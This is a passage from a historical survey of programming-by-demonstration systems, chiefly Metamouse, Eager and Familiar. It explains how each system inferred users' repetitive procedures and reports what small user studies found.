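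Myers accepts that a menu is sometimes better than demonstration. To demonstrate that a click toggles an option, a user has to show it twice, once with the option on and once with it off, because a single demonstration can't distinguish toggling from always turning the option on or always turning it off. Choosing "toggle" from a menu is probably quicker, and Peridot asks the designer to make this choice.

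Myers reports that inference has been more successful in highly constrained areas than in general-purpose programming, where earlier systems often guessed wrong and users had to study the resulting programs to check them. The survey also compares demonstrated procedures to spreadsheets, which people continue to write and test even though they often contain errors. The comparison is fair only if people test their procedures, and a user who answers yes to every question may not think to test them.

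### Preferences that come from the designer

Gilt, another Garnet tool, takes its preferences from the designer's own work. The designer adjusts one example, such as a large bold title at the top center of a window, and saves its properties as a named style. When the designer later places more text near that position, Gilt can infer that the style should apply. Myers expects these guesses to be more accurate than Peridot's because they don't depend on one set of default rules for everyone, but gives no test results.

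Gilt also lets the designer choose whether it makes no guesses, shows a ranked list of styles before applying one, or applies the most likely style immediately. In the immediate mode, a "Try Again" button replaces the guess with the next style on the list. This mode removes the confirmation question, which people tended to answer automatically, but the designer still has to notice when the result is wrong.

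C32, Garnet's spreadsheet for editing constraints, asks for confirmation only when a guess would make a larger change. If the user is writing a formula for an object's left edge and clicks near the right side of another object, C32 inserts a reference to that object's right edge without asking. The user can see the reference in the formula and easily delete it. But if the user copies a horizontal centering formula to center an object vertically, several references may need to change, with "left" becoming "top" and "width" becoming "height". C32 proposes these changes in a dialog box and waits for approval.

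## Metamouse, which ranks the features of a single action

David Maulsby and Ian Witten developed Metamouse at the University of Calgary between 1988 and 1991. Its users work in a simple drawing program that has only boxes and lines, where they teach repetitive editing jobs, such as spacing boxes evenly or reconnecting the lines in a chart, to a graphical turtle named Basil. Metamouse considers only one basic relation between objects, whether they touch, while Peridot compares a drawing with a list of about 50. But Metamouse also takes account of which action brought the objects together.

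During a lesson, Basil the turtle moves its snout to wherever the user last drew or moved something. When Metamouse detects that the user has begun to repeat a sequence, Basil offers to do the next step. A one-page manual presents Basil as a pupil that learns about space by touch, so that people will adjust their teaching to suit it without having to understand the software.

Maulsby described the design of Metamouse in a 1988 master's thesis, *Inducing Procedures Interactively*, when only a pilot version was running. *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration*, by Maulsby and Witten, describes the later version and what happened when people outside the project tried to teach it.

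### Learning from one example or from several

Machine learning researchers at the time distinguished similarity-based from explanation-based learning. In similarity-based learning, a system compares several examples and keeps the features they share. It may also use negative examples, which are cases the general rule should not cover. In explanation-based learning, the system generalizes from a single example by using a prior theory to pick out the features that matter.

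Suppose you want to know which keys will open a door, and someone shows you one that does. It is brass, with a red tag and a certain pattern of notches. If you understand locks, you can tell from this one key that the notches matter and the tag doesn't. Otherwise, you will have to compare several keys that work, and probably some that don't.

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) point out in *Explanation-Based Generalization* that most earlier research had taken the empirical approach of comparing examples. Explanation-based learning originally required a theory strong enough to prove the generalization. In that strict form, its basic goal is to help a system recognize more efficiently what it could already recognize, according to Danyluk (1989) in *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*. But Myers and colleagues note that some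 researchers also use the term "explanation-based learning" for systems that have only rules of thumb.

Metamouse is explanation-based in this looser sense. It analyzes one action at a time, using rules of thumb about which touches the user probably intended. To find loops and branches, it uses similarity-based learning, comparing each action with earlier ones. It treats the user's actions as positive examples and rejected predictions as negative ones.

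### Sorting bars by height

In Maulsby and Witten's main example, a user wants to rearrange the bars of a chart so that they get taller from left to right. The bars are boxes whose bottom edges are level. Suppose there are four bars, with heights of 80, 40, 65 and 100 pixels from left to right.

Basil has no concept of height, so the user needs a way to find the shortest bar by touch. The lesson goes like this:

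1. The user draws a short line at the left of the screen. This is the spacer, which will set the gap between bars. Its ends touch nothing, so Basil assumes that the user will want to choose its position on each run.
2. The user draws a horizontal line below the bars. This is the sweepline. Basil makes the same assumption, but the user corrects it in a dialog box, because this line should always start in the same place.
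3. The user drags the sweepline upward until it reaches the top of a bar. This is the shortest one.
4. The user moves that bar over to the spacer.
5. The user moves the spacer to the other side of the bar, ready for the next one.

If the user keeps raising the sweepline, it will reach the tops of the bars at 40, 65, 80 and 100 pixels, which is the order the user wants. This works wherever the bars are from left to right, as long as their bottom edges are level. If the shortest bar were 50 pixels higher up the screen, its top would be at 90, and the sweepline would reach it third.

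### Eight touches from one drag

When the sweepline stops at the top of the shortest bar, it also crosses the other three. Metamouse records two touches for each bar, so this one action produces eight:

| Bar | Where the sweepline touches it | Metamouse's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost, 80 pixels high | The midpoints of its left and right sides | Important |
| Second, 40 pixels high | Its two top corners | Important |
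| Third, 65 pixels high | Ordinary points on its left and right sides | Incidental |
| Rightmost, 100 pixels high | Ordinary points on its left and right sides | Incidental |

Metamouse also records the line's position, how far it moved, and its rough direction, which here is up. So the user may have wanted the line to stop at that exact height, move that exact distance, reach the top of a bar, or cross the middle of one.

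Metamouse chooses among them with fewer than 20 rules, which assign each touch to one of eight levels of significance. The touches at the highest level present become constraints, which the action must satisfy whenever Basil repeats it. The rules depend on three aspects of a touch.

One criterion Metamouse uses to rank a touch between objects is whether the action caused it. If a user slides a box along a line until it bumps into another box, the box was already touching the line before the move. The touch with the other box is new, so Metamouse ranks it higher.

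The rules also count degrees of freedom, meaning the number of ways the moved object could shift without breaking the contact:

- A corner touching a corner has 0 degrees of freedom. Any movement would separate them.
- A corner touching an edge has 1. The sweepline could slide left or right and still pass through the top corner of the shortest bar.
- An edge touching an edge has 2. The sweepline could slide left or right, or move up or down, and still cross the side of the tallest bar.

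Metamouse treats the midpoint of a side like a corner, so the sweepline's touches with the leftmost bar also have 1 degree of freedom.

Finally, the rules test whether an earlier step has already determined which object is meant. When the user moves a bar to the spacer, only one spacer is possible. But when the sweepline meets a bar for the first time, the user might want that particular bar or any bar like it.

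The highest level is "determining". A touch at this level, such as the one between the bar and the spacer, involves particular objects and particular points on them, so Basil has exactly one place to go. The lowest level is "trivial", for touches that are true by definition. If an action produces no touch above the trivial level, Metamouse uses the absolute position instead.

In the sweepline example, the drag caused all eight touches and all four bars are new to Basil, so the touches differ only in their degrees of freedom. The four touches with 1 degree of freedom tie for the highest rating, and Metamouse treats the other four as incidental.

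### Why precision suggests intent

Cypher and colleagues explain that Metamouse favors precise touches because they are less likely to happen by chance. Suppose a line stops at a random height along the side of a bar 100 pixels high. It will always cross the side, but it will come within a pixel of the midpoint only about 3 times in 100. Stopping there is therefore some evidence that the user was aiming for the midpoint.

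Metamouse favors touches that the action caused for a similar reason. A touch that existed before the action would probably have been there whatever the user was trying to do, so it is little evidence of the action's purpose.

Two of the four winning touches are nevertheless coincidences. The user was aiming for the top of a bar 40 pixels high. The bar next to it is exactly twice as high, so a line at the top of one must also cross the middle of the other. The calculation above treats each touch as a separate event, but here one deliberate touch produced the others. Drawings contain many equal sizes and simple proportions, so such coincidences are probably much more common in them than among random shapes.

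Metamouse shows its ranking by putting small tacks on the drawing, black for important touches and white for incidental ones. The user clicks the two black tacks on the leftmost bar, which turns them white. Maulsby, Witten and colleagues (1990) call this approach default reasoning, in which the system guesses first and the user corrects it.

If the user left those tacks black, on the next pass Basil would look for a bar whose top was level with the middle of another bar. With bars of these heights, it would presumably find none, and the sorting would stop after one bar.

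Tacks let the user correct part of a guess without rejecting all of it. They also make the guess visible before the procedure goes wrong, whereas a wrong constraint in Peridot may be invisible until the drawing changes. But Metamouse sometimes revises a guess without showing the change. If an incidental touch involves an object that a later step needs, Metamouse reclassifies the touch as important. Maulsby and Witten list this as a weakness because it can override a choice the user has already made.

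### Which bar comes next

The constraints specify that the sweepline should stop at the two top corners of a bar, but not which bar. To settle this, Metamouse checks whether each object has appeared in an earlier step. The sweepline has, so Metamouse assumes that the user means the same line again. The shortest bar is new, so Metamouse treats it as an example of something to search for.

On the next pass, Basil looks for a bar it has not yet used in this step, searches upward, and takes the first one in its path. These conditions form a data description, much like the ones SmallStar's users chose from a sheet, but Metamouse can't display it. The user can see which touches count but can't see why Basil chose a particular bar, except by watching what it does next.

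Metamouse decides which features of an action matter almost entirely from the first example. Direction is the only feature it generalizes by comparing examples. If a user moves one box to the right and the next one to the left, it can learn that either direction is acceptable. But it can't learn from a second example that one of its constraints was a coincidence. If a user rejects a wrong prediction and demonstrates the right action, the same rules can produce the same wrong generalization from the new demonstration.

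### Predicting the next action

Metamouse gives each generalized action a label and stores the procedure as production rules, which link a context to a prediction. The context is what has just happened, and the prediction is what should happen next. Metamouse starts with the shortest context that will work, which is usually a single action. After one bar, it has learned most of these rules:

| Rule | What has just happened | What happens next |
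|---|---|---|
| R4 | Select the sweepline | Drag it up to the top of a bar |
| R5 | Drag the sweepline to the top of a bar | Select that bar |
| R6 | Select the bar | Drag it to the spacer |
| R7 | Drag the bar to the spacer | Select the spacer |
| R8 | Select the spacer | Drag it to the other side of the bar |
| R9 | Drag the spacer | Select the sweepline |

The last rule, R9, is incomplete until the user selects the sweepline a second time. Metamouse recognizes this as an action it has seen before and completes the rule. R9 now leads back to R4, so the rules form a loop. Basil therefore offers to drag the sweepline to the next bar and, if the user agrees, continues through the remaining bars, asking for approval at each step.

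Basil can begin predicting after one complete pass and one repeated action, so recognizing repetition correctly is important. Metamouse matches two actions only if their constraints match, ignoring any features it has rated as incidental. Maulsby and Witten tried looser matching in a pilot project, but it led to false predictions. They also tried comparing a new action with earlier ones before ranking its touches, which worked badly because an incidental touch in the new action could match an important one in an earlier action.

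### How the loop ends

After the fourth bar, R4 requires the sweepline to move up to another bar, but there isn't one. Basil can't satisfy the constraints, so the loop stops and Basil asks the user what to do.

The user deletes the sweepline, then selects and deletes the spacer. From this, Metamouse learns to delete the sweepline when it fails to find a bar (R10), and to select the spacer after deleting the sweepline (R11).

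This creates a conflict. According to R8, the user should drag the spacer after selecting it, but this time the user deleted it. Metamouse resolves the conflict by making a context longer:

- R8 becomes: after dragging a bar and then selecting the spacer, drag the spacer.
- R12 is new: after selecting the spacer, delete it.

Within the loop, the user always drags a bar just before selecting the spacer, so R8 still applies. At the end of the task, the user has just deleted the sweepline, so R12 applies instead of R8.

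Metamouse tries to lengthen the older rule first, because actions that have followed one another on many passes probably make a reliable context. Sometimes this doesn't work. If the user had resized a bar on one pass instead of dragging it, the longer version of R8 would not cover that pass. Metamouse would then leave R8 alone and lengthen R12, so that it applied only after deleting the sweepline and selecting the spacer. In the worst case, it can use the entire history of the lesson as the context, which is always enough to tell two situations apart.

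When the user rejects a prediction, Metamouse makes the same kind of repair. It doesn't ask the user whether the rejected action was a mistake, was wrong only at that point, or depended on a condition Basil can't detect. This spares the user some difficult questions, but a faulty rule can remain in the program and apply again later.

Tinker handled branches by asking the user for a test to distinguish two examples. Metamouse finds the difference itself, but it considers only which actions came before and whether an action was possible. It can learn to do one thing when there is another bar and something else when there isn't, but it has no direct way to learn that a user treats wide bars differently from narrow ones.

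After the lesson, the procedure appears in a menu. When the user runs it on another chart, Basil draws the sweepline and the spacer, lets the user adjust the spacer, and then sorts the bars, however many there are.

### Drawing the measurements

The spacer and the sweepline are construction lines, which a user draws only to guide the work and deletes afterwards. Metamouse depends on them because it does not record most of what a person can see in a drawing, such as whether two objects are aligned or how far apart they are. It records touches between two objects only if the user has selected one of them, so to teach Basil about a chain of connected boxes, the user has to select different parts of the chain in turn.

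Maulsby and Witten limited the system in this way because checking the whole screen for every possible relation would take too many tests and leave too many interpretations to choose from. Construction lines turn a hidden relation into a touch that Metamouse can record.

A 1989 paper by Maulsby and Witten, *Teaching a Mouse How to Draw*, illustrates this with a task in which the user arranges boxes at equal distances from a central point. The user draws a line to serve as a ruler, with one end at the center, and moves each box until its middle meets the other end. The system then only has to detect the same contact each time. Without the ruler, the user would have to judge the distances by eye and might place the boxes 98, 103 and 100 pixels away. The system would have to infer from the coordinates that the distances were meant to be equal.

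The arch from the first section shows how a construction can settle what a user means. To make the two pillars match, a user could draw a line across the top of the first pillar from corner to corner, move it to where the other pillar belongs, and make that pillar fit the line. This demonstration fits the reading "the first pillar's width" but doesn't support "a third of its own height", even though both readings give 40 pixels.

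In ordinary explanation-based learning, the system uses its theory to explain the example. In Metamouse, as Maulsby and Witten acknowledge, the user supplies much of the explanation by deciding what to construct. A Tinker user who selects "(Above From)" instead of Block-Z does much the same thing. Both users have to know which relation matters and find a way to express it, in Lisp for Tinker and in lines and boxes for Metamouse.

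Metamouse users are not limited to relations the designer thought of. Maulsby and Witten say that special-purpose constraints make Peridot more efficient than Metamouse for specifying relations, but argue that Metamouse is more extensible because users can invent new constructions.

When an action ends without touching anything, Basil asks for an explanation. In the 1989 design, the user could answer that Basil should always stop there, always move that far, or ask the user where to stop. The user could also answer that they had forgotten to construct the position. Asking for an explanation enforced one of VanLehn's felicity conditions, that a lesson should not depend on objects the pupil can't see.

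### Early evidence about construction lines

Maulsby and Witten had reason to expect trouble with this approach. Before building Metamouse, they recorded people doing seven or eight tasks in an hour with MacDraw, a popular drawing program. With one exception, uncoached beginners used few or no construction lines and measured by eye instead. Coached beginners started to use constructions on their own after three or four tasks, but still needed advice throughout. Maulsby and Witten concluded that these methods "are not natural to most users".

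The recordings also contained a lot of irrelevant activity. People made false starts, experimented on copies of the drawing, and made pointless movements while thinking. They also switched methods partway through a task. Witten and Maulsby (1988) describe close interaction with the user as a way to suppress this variation. If Basil predicts the next step as soon as it can, the user has fewer chances to do the same thing in a different way. Users can also tell Basil to stop watching while they work something out.

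The pilot version learned quickly from recordings of people using its own drawing program. In a task of spacing boxes along a line, it predicted 12 of the 35 steps the first time and all 27 the second time. In a task of lining boxes up against a sloping guide, it predicted 8 of 20 steps the first time and all 24 the second time. In a task of reconnecting the sides of a polygon, it predicted every step of the second recording, but only 1 of 4 when the user moved one end of a line instead of the whole line. It then predicted every step in the next three recordings.

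These results suggest that the learning method works when it gets suitable demonstrations, but they don't show whether people can produce such demonstrations after reading one page about Basil the turtle. Maulsby's thesis reported that the metaphor was easy to understand in tests, but understanding that Basil works by touch is easier than inventing a construction that sorts bars by height.

### Teaching Basil

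The later user study tested this with seven people, four in a pilot and three in the main experiment. Three were programmers, three were geologists, and one was a graphic designer. The geologists had never used drawing programs, but after years of mapping contours they could align and space objects almost perfectly by eye, so they had little reason to draw construction lines.

Each person read the manual and then attempted six tasks:

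| Task | What the user has to do | Construction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze and align | Shrink or move boxes so that each group lines up at the bottom | None |
| Pancaker | Make the boxes in each group the same height | None |
| Picket fence | Space boxes evenly | A line or box to set the gap |
| Sort by height | Put boxes in order of height, evenly spaced | A spacer, and ideally a sweepline |
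| Stairway | Line up the corners of boxes along a sloping guide | A guideline |
| Organization chart | Line up boxes and reconnect the lines attached to them | A guideline |

Maulsby and Witten planned to compare how long each task took with and without Basil. People did each task without help, then with Basil, then without help again, so that any benefit from practice would count against Metamouse. But the program crashed often, and they found watching and interviewing people more informative than timing them. They stopped after seven people because the problems were already clear.

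At first, most users expected Basil to recognize simple relations such as even spacing, although the manual explained that it couldn't. When it failed on the picket fence, they immediately understood why. After that, all but one consistently anticipated the need to construct spatial relations.

Users who knew they needed a construction could not always think of one. They readily drew a line to align boxes against, but had to think harder about spacing. One person drew a horizontal line through all the boxes to suggest that they should be spaced horizontally. Another person might have understood the hint, but Metamouse registered only a line touching several boxes.

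Almost nobody invented a tool that moved. Only one person, a programmer, made a sweepline, for the stairway task. Nobody used one to sort by height, although the manual illustrated scanning in one direction for the next object. Maulsby and Witten's full report on the study, *Metamouse on Trial* (1991), says that people learn to use static constructions rather than dynamic ones.

None of the users believed that Basil knew about height. They thought they were supposed to express it through touch, which they thought was impossible. Several said they would rather tell Basil about properties and relations in words.

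This is a serious problem for the design. The users knew which bar was shortest and had no difficulty sorting the bars themselves, but the sorting example depends on realizing that a rising line will meet level bars in order of height. Realizing that already means solving a small programming problem.

### When a good construction made things worse

Some failures came from how Metamouse chooses objects, not from the users' ingenuity. Metamouse searches for a new object only if Basil has not encountered the current one before. If Basil has already touched a box, Metamouse interprets the action as referring to that particular box, so it can't start a set iteration with an object from earlier in the lesson.

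One of the geologists devised a useful wedge-shaped tool, as the manual asked, but it included a line that passed through most of the boxes. Drawing the line made Basil touch those boxes. Each later demonstration then appeared to involve one particular box that Basil had already touched, so Metamouse never found the loop.

The same restriction prevents users from going through a set of objects once for one purpose and then again for another, which is an ordinary way to work. A user can't align a group of bars and then sort them in the same lesson. People also tended to move all the boxes in the organization chart before reconnecting any of the lines, but Metamouse could learn only if they moved one box and reconnected its line before going on to the next.

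Users could not work this out from watching the turtle. They assumed that Basil could repeat an action for all objects of the same type, or all objects touching a particular one, and were confused when it did not. Maulsby and Witten call this limit "a rather bizarre restriction". It is separate from the ranking of touches, so a better way of handling sets might have prevented many of these failures without changing the ranking.

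### What users wanted instead

Users liked the turtle and said it helped them understand and remember what Basil could do. It bothered them that Basil often failed to predict anything. Few complained about its wrong predictions, and none complained that it predicted too early. Nobody, including the programmers, wanted to see a written listing of the program.

They expected Basil to learn from one example and keep improving as it saw more. Metamouse mostly couldn't keep improving, because it fixed the constraints for each action after seeing it once. Most people said they would use something like Metamouse if it could learn from its mistakes and take spoken instructions.

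The study had only seven users, and crashes must have made the tasks harder. The users also had less than ten minutes of experience before they reached the two hardest tasks, and Maulsby and Witten concede that they may have taken minimal training too far. More practice might have produced more sweeplines. But the earlier MacDraw recordings had suggested the same difficulty, since even people with a coach beside them kept needing advice about constructions.

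The study is much less informative about the ranking rules. The chapter does not report how often the black tacks marked the touches that users intended, so there is no figure comparable to Peridot's 80%.

Maulsby and Witten concluded that constructions are useful but should not be the only basis for teaching, since few people have strong intuitions about them. They recommended that a system also infer spatial relations by comparing several examples, provide ready-made tools for teaching, and accept instructions in words. Metamouse had taken 11,000 lines of code and still had many bugs, so they began their next system, Turvy, with a simulated prototype.

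## Eager, which shows its guess by anticipating the next step

Metamouse's users had to announce each lesson, answer questions about it and approve every step. Eager, which Allen Cypher built at Apple, requires none of this. It runs constantly in the background, and when it detects that the user is repeating something, it highlights what it predicts the user will select next. Cypher (1991) calls this technique anticipation.

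Eager works in HyperCard, a Macintosh program that stores information on "cards" that hold text and buttons. A set of cards is a "stack". An address book might be a stack with one card for each person.

Cypher (1991) compares Eager to Key Watch, an IBM PC tool that monitored typing and beeped when someone immediately repeated the same keystrokes. Eager also looks for sequences that change in a regular way with each repetition, so it has to work out what is changing and how.

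### Listing the subjects of messages

In Cypher's main example, a stack holds a user's mail, with one message on each card, and the user wants a numbered list of the subjects. The user copies the first subject, goes to the list, types "1. " and pastes. The user then does the same with the second message, but types "2. " before pasting. When the user reaches the third message, the Eager icon appears and the subject of that message turns green.

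Eager hasn't selected anything yet. The user selects and copies the subject as usual, then goes to the list, where Eager shows its next prediction, "3. " followed by a paste. It then correctly predicts the move to the fourth message. The user is now confident that Eager's guess is right, so they click the icon and choose "Finish The Task". Eager writes a program in HyperCard's scripting language, runs it, and stops after the last message.

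The user confirms Eager's guess by doing what it has highlighted and rejects it by doing anything else. In Peridot, a "no" from the user showed only that one guess was wrong. In Eager, the rejection also shows what the user wanted to do instead. Eager then looks for another guess that fits both this action and the earlier ones.

Cypher admits to sometimes not recording a macro because it might not work. Checking Eager's guess wastes no effort, because the user carries on with the task while checking. The user also doesn't have to understand a general rule. After someone clicks button 1 and then button 2, Eager infers "select button *i*", but the user only sees button 3 turn green.

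### When two actions are similar

HyperCard reports each action to Eager, which searches back through the history for a similar one. Cypher's 1993 chapter *Eager* explains that two actions are similar if they use the same type of command and their objects fit a regular pattern. Tuesday and Wednesday fit a pattern, as do button 6 and button 7. Using button 6 both times also fits a pattern, because Eager accepts constants.

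When Eager finds a similar pair, it assumes that the second action begins the second pass of a loop. The first pass then consists of the first action and everything after it, up to the second. In the mail example, the first similar pair is the two copy commands. Eager compares each later action with its partner in the first pass, and if every pair fits a pattern, it has found a loop:

| Step | First pass | Second pass | What Eager expects next |
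|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the subject | Card 2, words 2 through 3 | Card 3, words 2 through 5 | Card 4, second through last word |
| Go to the list | The list | The list | The list |
| Type a number | "1. " | "2. " | "3. " |
| Paste | The copied subject | The copied subject | The copied subject |
| Go to the next message | Card 3 | Card 4 | Card 5 |

The first row is the hardest to interpret. The first subject is "Trial info", which HyperCard reports as words 2 through 3 of the line. The second is "Some more good ideas", words 2 through 5. From the end positions alone, one might guess that the next selection should end at word 7.

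HyperCard also reports that the first line has three words and the second has five. Each selection therefore ends at the last word of its line, and Eager can describe both as "the second through the last word". This data description works for subjects of any length, but Eager could not have found it without the line lengths from HyperCard.

For whole numbers, Eager looks for constants, consecutive numbers, and sequences that change by a fixed amount. It also accepts approximate matches. Suppose a user places three buttons down a card at 50, 72 and 91 pixels. The gaps are 22 and 19, so no sequence fits exactly. But the formula 20*i* + 30 gives 50, 70 and 90 when *i* is 1, 2 and 3, and each button is within 2 pixels of the matching position. Eager would predict the fourth button at about 110.

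As with the spacing of Peridot's rows, two passes can't confirm a sequence like this, so the third number is the first real test.

Eager splits text into letters, numbers, punctuation and spaces, and looks for a pattern in each part. From "1. " to "2. ", the number increases by one while the period and space stay the same. Eager also recognizes alphabetical order, changes in capitalization, and familiar sequences such as Roman numerals and the days of the week.

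### Which pattern comes first

Sometimes the same objects fit more than one pattern. The application's developer decides the order in which Eager tries them. For HyperCard cards, Eager looks for a pattern in the number, then the name, then the ID.

Suppose a user copies card 5, called Monday, and then card 6, called Tuesday. Card 7 is called Notes, and card 8 is called Wednesday. Eager tries card numbers before names, so it anticipates that the user will copy card 7, Notes. If the developer had put names first, Eager would have anticipated Wednesday. A user who wants Wednesday can copy it anyway. The numbers 5, 6 and 8 don't rise by a fixed amount, but the names still follow the days of the week, so Eager can presumably switch to names.

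Developers can also tell Eager which differences to ignore. HyperCard users can go to the next, previous, first or last card, return to the card they last visited, or choose from small pictures of the 25 most recent cards. Eager treats these commands as interchangeable. It looks for a pattern in where the user ended up or how many cards they moved, so they can take a different route each time.

Some commands can also replace earlier ones in Eager's history. If a user selects one piece of text and then another, Eager drops the first selection. These rules relax two of the felicity conditions for software, that users should demonstrate a procedure consistently and leave out unnecessary actions.

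Eager needs a lot of domain knowledge. It took 5,000 lines of code to make HyperCard report users' actions in enough detail and display the highlighting, and another 800 to define HyperCard's commands for Eager.

### What a green button can rule out

Cypher gives an example in which a user moves two buttons, both called "Next Step", 80 pixels to the right. Button 1 goes from (0, 21) to (80, 21), and button 2 goes from (16, 50) to (96, 50). These moves fit at least four interpretations.

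To see how far anticipation can separate them, suppose the card has three more buttons: button 3, "Help", at (40, 100); button 4, "Index", at (32, 79); and button 5, "Next Step", at (10, 130).

| Reading | Next button to move | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the next button by number 80 pixels right | Button 3 | (120, 100) |
| Move the button at the next position in the sequence, (32, 79), 80 pixels right | Button 4 | (112, 79) |
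| Move the next button by number to horizontal position 80 + 16(*i* − 1) | Button 3 | (112, 100) |
| Move every button called "Next Step" 80 pixels right | Button 5 | (90, 130) |

If button 3 turns green, the user can see that Eager isn't following the names or the sequence of positions. But the color can't show whether Eager is following the first or the third reading, because both begin with button 3 and differ only in where the button should go.

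If button 3 had been at (32, 79) instead, the first three readings would all have predicted the same move. This does no harm if they also agree about every remaining button, because Eager's program only has to finish the current task, whereas Peridot's menus had to work later with other data. The danger is that two readings may agree about the third button but disagree about the ninth, after the user has clicked the icon and stopped checking.

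### Seven people who had not heard of Eager

Seven people tried Eager in a user study at Apple. Each had three repetitive tasks to do in HyperCard, and nobody told them anything about Eager.

Users did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even though people used different strategies and some changed their method partway through. One person used the Next button to reach the end of a stack and later switched to the Last command. Others went past the card they wanted and then went back.

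The study doesn't show how often people's ordinary work contains loops that Eager can find, or how often Eager would misread them. Cypher planned a field study to answer both questions.

Three people clicked the icon as soon as it appeared. Three others noticed it, did several more steps by hand, and then clicked. Their comments suggest that they had worked out what the green highlighting meant. One remarked, "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do." The seventh person did every task by hand and never clicked the icon.

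Half of the people who used Eager accepted its guess without checking it, much as Peridot's users tended to answer yes to every question. They may have done so only because they were curious about a strange icon. Cypher wanted the field study to show whether experienced users would also skip the check, and whether some would never notice the highlighting.

The finding that most struck Cypher was that everyone was uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack before modifying it, so that the user can recover from a mistake. Cypher also added a stepping mode that pauses for confirmation before each action. This mode brings back the step-by-step approval that Eager was meant to avoid, but only once the user has asked Eager to take over.

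Eager had also appeared too early a few times, after detecting a simple but meaningless pattern. It now waits for two complete passes, or three if the pattern is extremely simple.

Cypher also changed the icon to make it easier to notice and understand. The original showed a man in a chair who clapped when Eager anticipated correctly, and some people couldn't see what this had to do with repetitive tasks. Cypher replaced the man with a cat, which moves the mouse with its paw when Eager takes over. The cat is green, to connect it with the highlighting, and it moves when it first appears. Cypher had not yet tested whether these changes solved the problems.

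### Where will it stop?

In *Program Synthesis*, a lecture that presents Eager as a classic system, Blackwell (2021) imagines software offering to "do others the same way" and asks how it determines what "others" are and what "the same way" is. Anticipation helps users check "the same way", because they can watch Eager predict each step, but it helps much less with what counts as "others".

Suppose a user wants to delete all ten documents in a folder. After the user deletes two, Eager highlights the third in green. It would do this whether it had inferred a program that empties the folder or one that deletes every document on the disk. The two programs make the same predictions until the folder is empty, so the user could mistake one for the other. Cypher uses this kind of mistake to illustrate the main weakness of anticipation, which is that it can't show when a loop will end.

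Eager therefore takes the cautious option of stopping a loop at the end of the first structure that contains the loop's objects, using domain knowledge about which objects are part of which others. For example, it stops at the last card in the stack if the user is copying cards, and at the bottom of the card if the user is creating buttons in a column. Cypher suggests that Eager could reasonably ask the user whether to continue to the next level, such as from one folder to the rest of the disk.

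The rule stops Eager from going too far beyond the example, but the user may want it to stop sooner. Someone who wants to list only this week's messages would get the subject of every remaining message in the stack. The highlighting would be correct for every message the user checked, so the user would have no warning that Eager would continue past the end of the week.

### Why Eager has no branches

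Eager can't learn branches or nested loops (loops inside other loops). It also can't learn repetitions spread out over time, such as adding the date whenever the user starts a new letter, or tasks where some steps depend on the user's judgment. Cypher's example of such a task is deleting the names of people who are no longer friends.

These restrictions make loops easier to recognize. Every action in the second pass must match the corresponding action in the first, so if one doesn't, Eager rules out a repetitive task. If a mismatch could also mean that the user had taken a different branch or made a personal choice, Eager would have to check many more explanations.

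Suppose the user copies the subjects of messages 2, 4 and 6. Eager can interpret this as copying every second message. If Eager allowed branches, the example could also mean copying every message from a particular person, every message with an attachment, or every message longer than a page. The user might also just be choosing the interesting ones. Cypher says that allowing for branches and personal choices would "greatly increase the ambiguity", and attributes some of Eager's success to its limited range.

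In 1991 Cypher was working on a system that would extend Eager to branches, nested loops and steps left to the user, and expected it to need a redesigned interface.

### Familiar, which puts its predictions into words

Eager never came into general use. Gordon Paynter's doctoral thesis, *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (2000), attributes this partly to the changes Eager required to applications and to the Macintosh operating system. Paynter and Ian Witten, one of the designers of Metamouse, built a successor called Familiar at the University of Waikato in New Zealand.

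Familiar relies on AppleScript, a scripting language that some Macintosh applications already used to report what their users did. Paynter and Witten explain in *Domain-Independent Programming by Demonstration in Existing Applications* that Familiar can work with such an application as soon as someone installs it. But few applications reported their users' actions, and some of those did so badly. Microsoft Word, for instance, disabled the mouse during recording.

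Familiar, like Eager, predicts the next step while the user carries on with a task. But the user has to choose "Begin Recording" first, and Familiar shows its predictions as text in a separate window. A typical prediction is an AppleScript command such as "select file 'apple'". Highlighting the file itself would have required domain knowledge about each application.

The window shows all the steps in the next pass, whereas Eager could show only one at a time. The user can run the whole pass, run just the first few steps, or reject the loop and see another.

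Familiar can explain its predictions too. In one example, a user arranges files in a row, starting with "plum" and then "peach". Familiar normally predicts "apple" next, but Paynter and Witten forced it to predict "peach" again to demonstrate the explanations. When the user asked why, Familiar explained that it had inferred they were positioning the same file each time. The user clicked on the prediction to change it to "apple", and the new explanation was that they were going through all the files in the folder.

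### Mistakes and competing predictions

People in Cypher's study made small mistakes and Eager still found the pattern, so Paynter's claim that Eager does not tolerate mistakes in a demonstration seems too strong. But the mistakes that Cypher describes were in navigation, where Eager had special rules for ignoring differences.

Familiar has a more general method. It takes the user's latest action and treats each earlier action of the same type as the end of a pass. It then looks for the steps that all the passes share. One person converting image files moved a window during the second pass to get a better view. The first pass had no such step, so Familiar left it out and correctly predicted a six-step loop.

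Familiar also chooses between readings differently. Eager relies on an order that developers set in advance, while Familiar uses rules that estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. Paynter produced these rules by applying machine learning to a set of training tasks. In the fruit example, they gave "apple" a probability of 7.3% and "peach" a probability of zero, so Familiar displayed "apple", which was correct despite the low estimate.

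In *Applying machine learning to programming by demonstration*, Paynter and Witten (2004) report that decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple tests, chose better than hand-written rules of thumb. The trees did better still when Familiar kept updating them during the user's task. But Paynter warns that the training tasks were few and may reflect the habits of the person who performed them.

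Familiar can also learn simple choices. In another example, a user sorts documents into one folder for word processing and another for spreadsheets. At first, Familiar predicts that the next document will go into the same folder as the last. After the user corrects it, Familiar learns that the folder depends on the file type. But it can't learn nested loops or loops whose steps differ from one pass to the next.

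Familiar doesn't infer when a loop should end either, so the user has to type the number of passes. When sorting the documents, the user typed 1,000, and Familiar stopped after 135 because there were no files left. Paynter suggests that Familiar could propose a number and explain it. For example, if a folder has nine files and the user has already moved three, Familiar could propose six more passes.

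### Testing Familiar

Ten students and recent graduates tried an early version of Familiar in 1998. After a tutorial, they worked on two long tasks, copying a printed calendar into a spreadsheet and converting 63 image files to another format.

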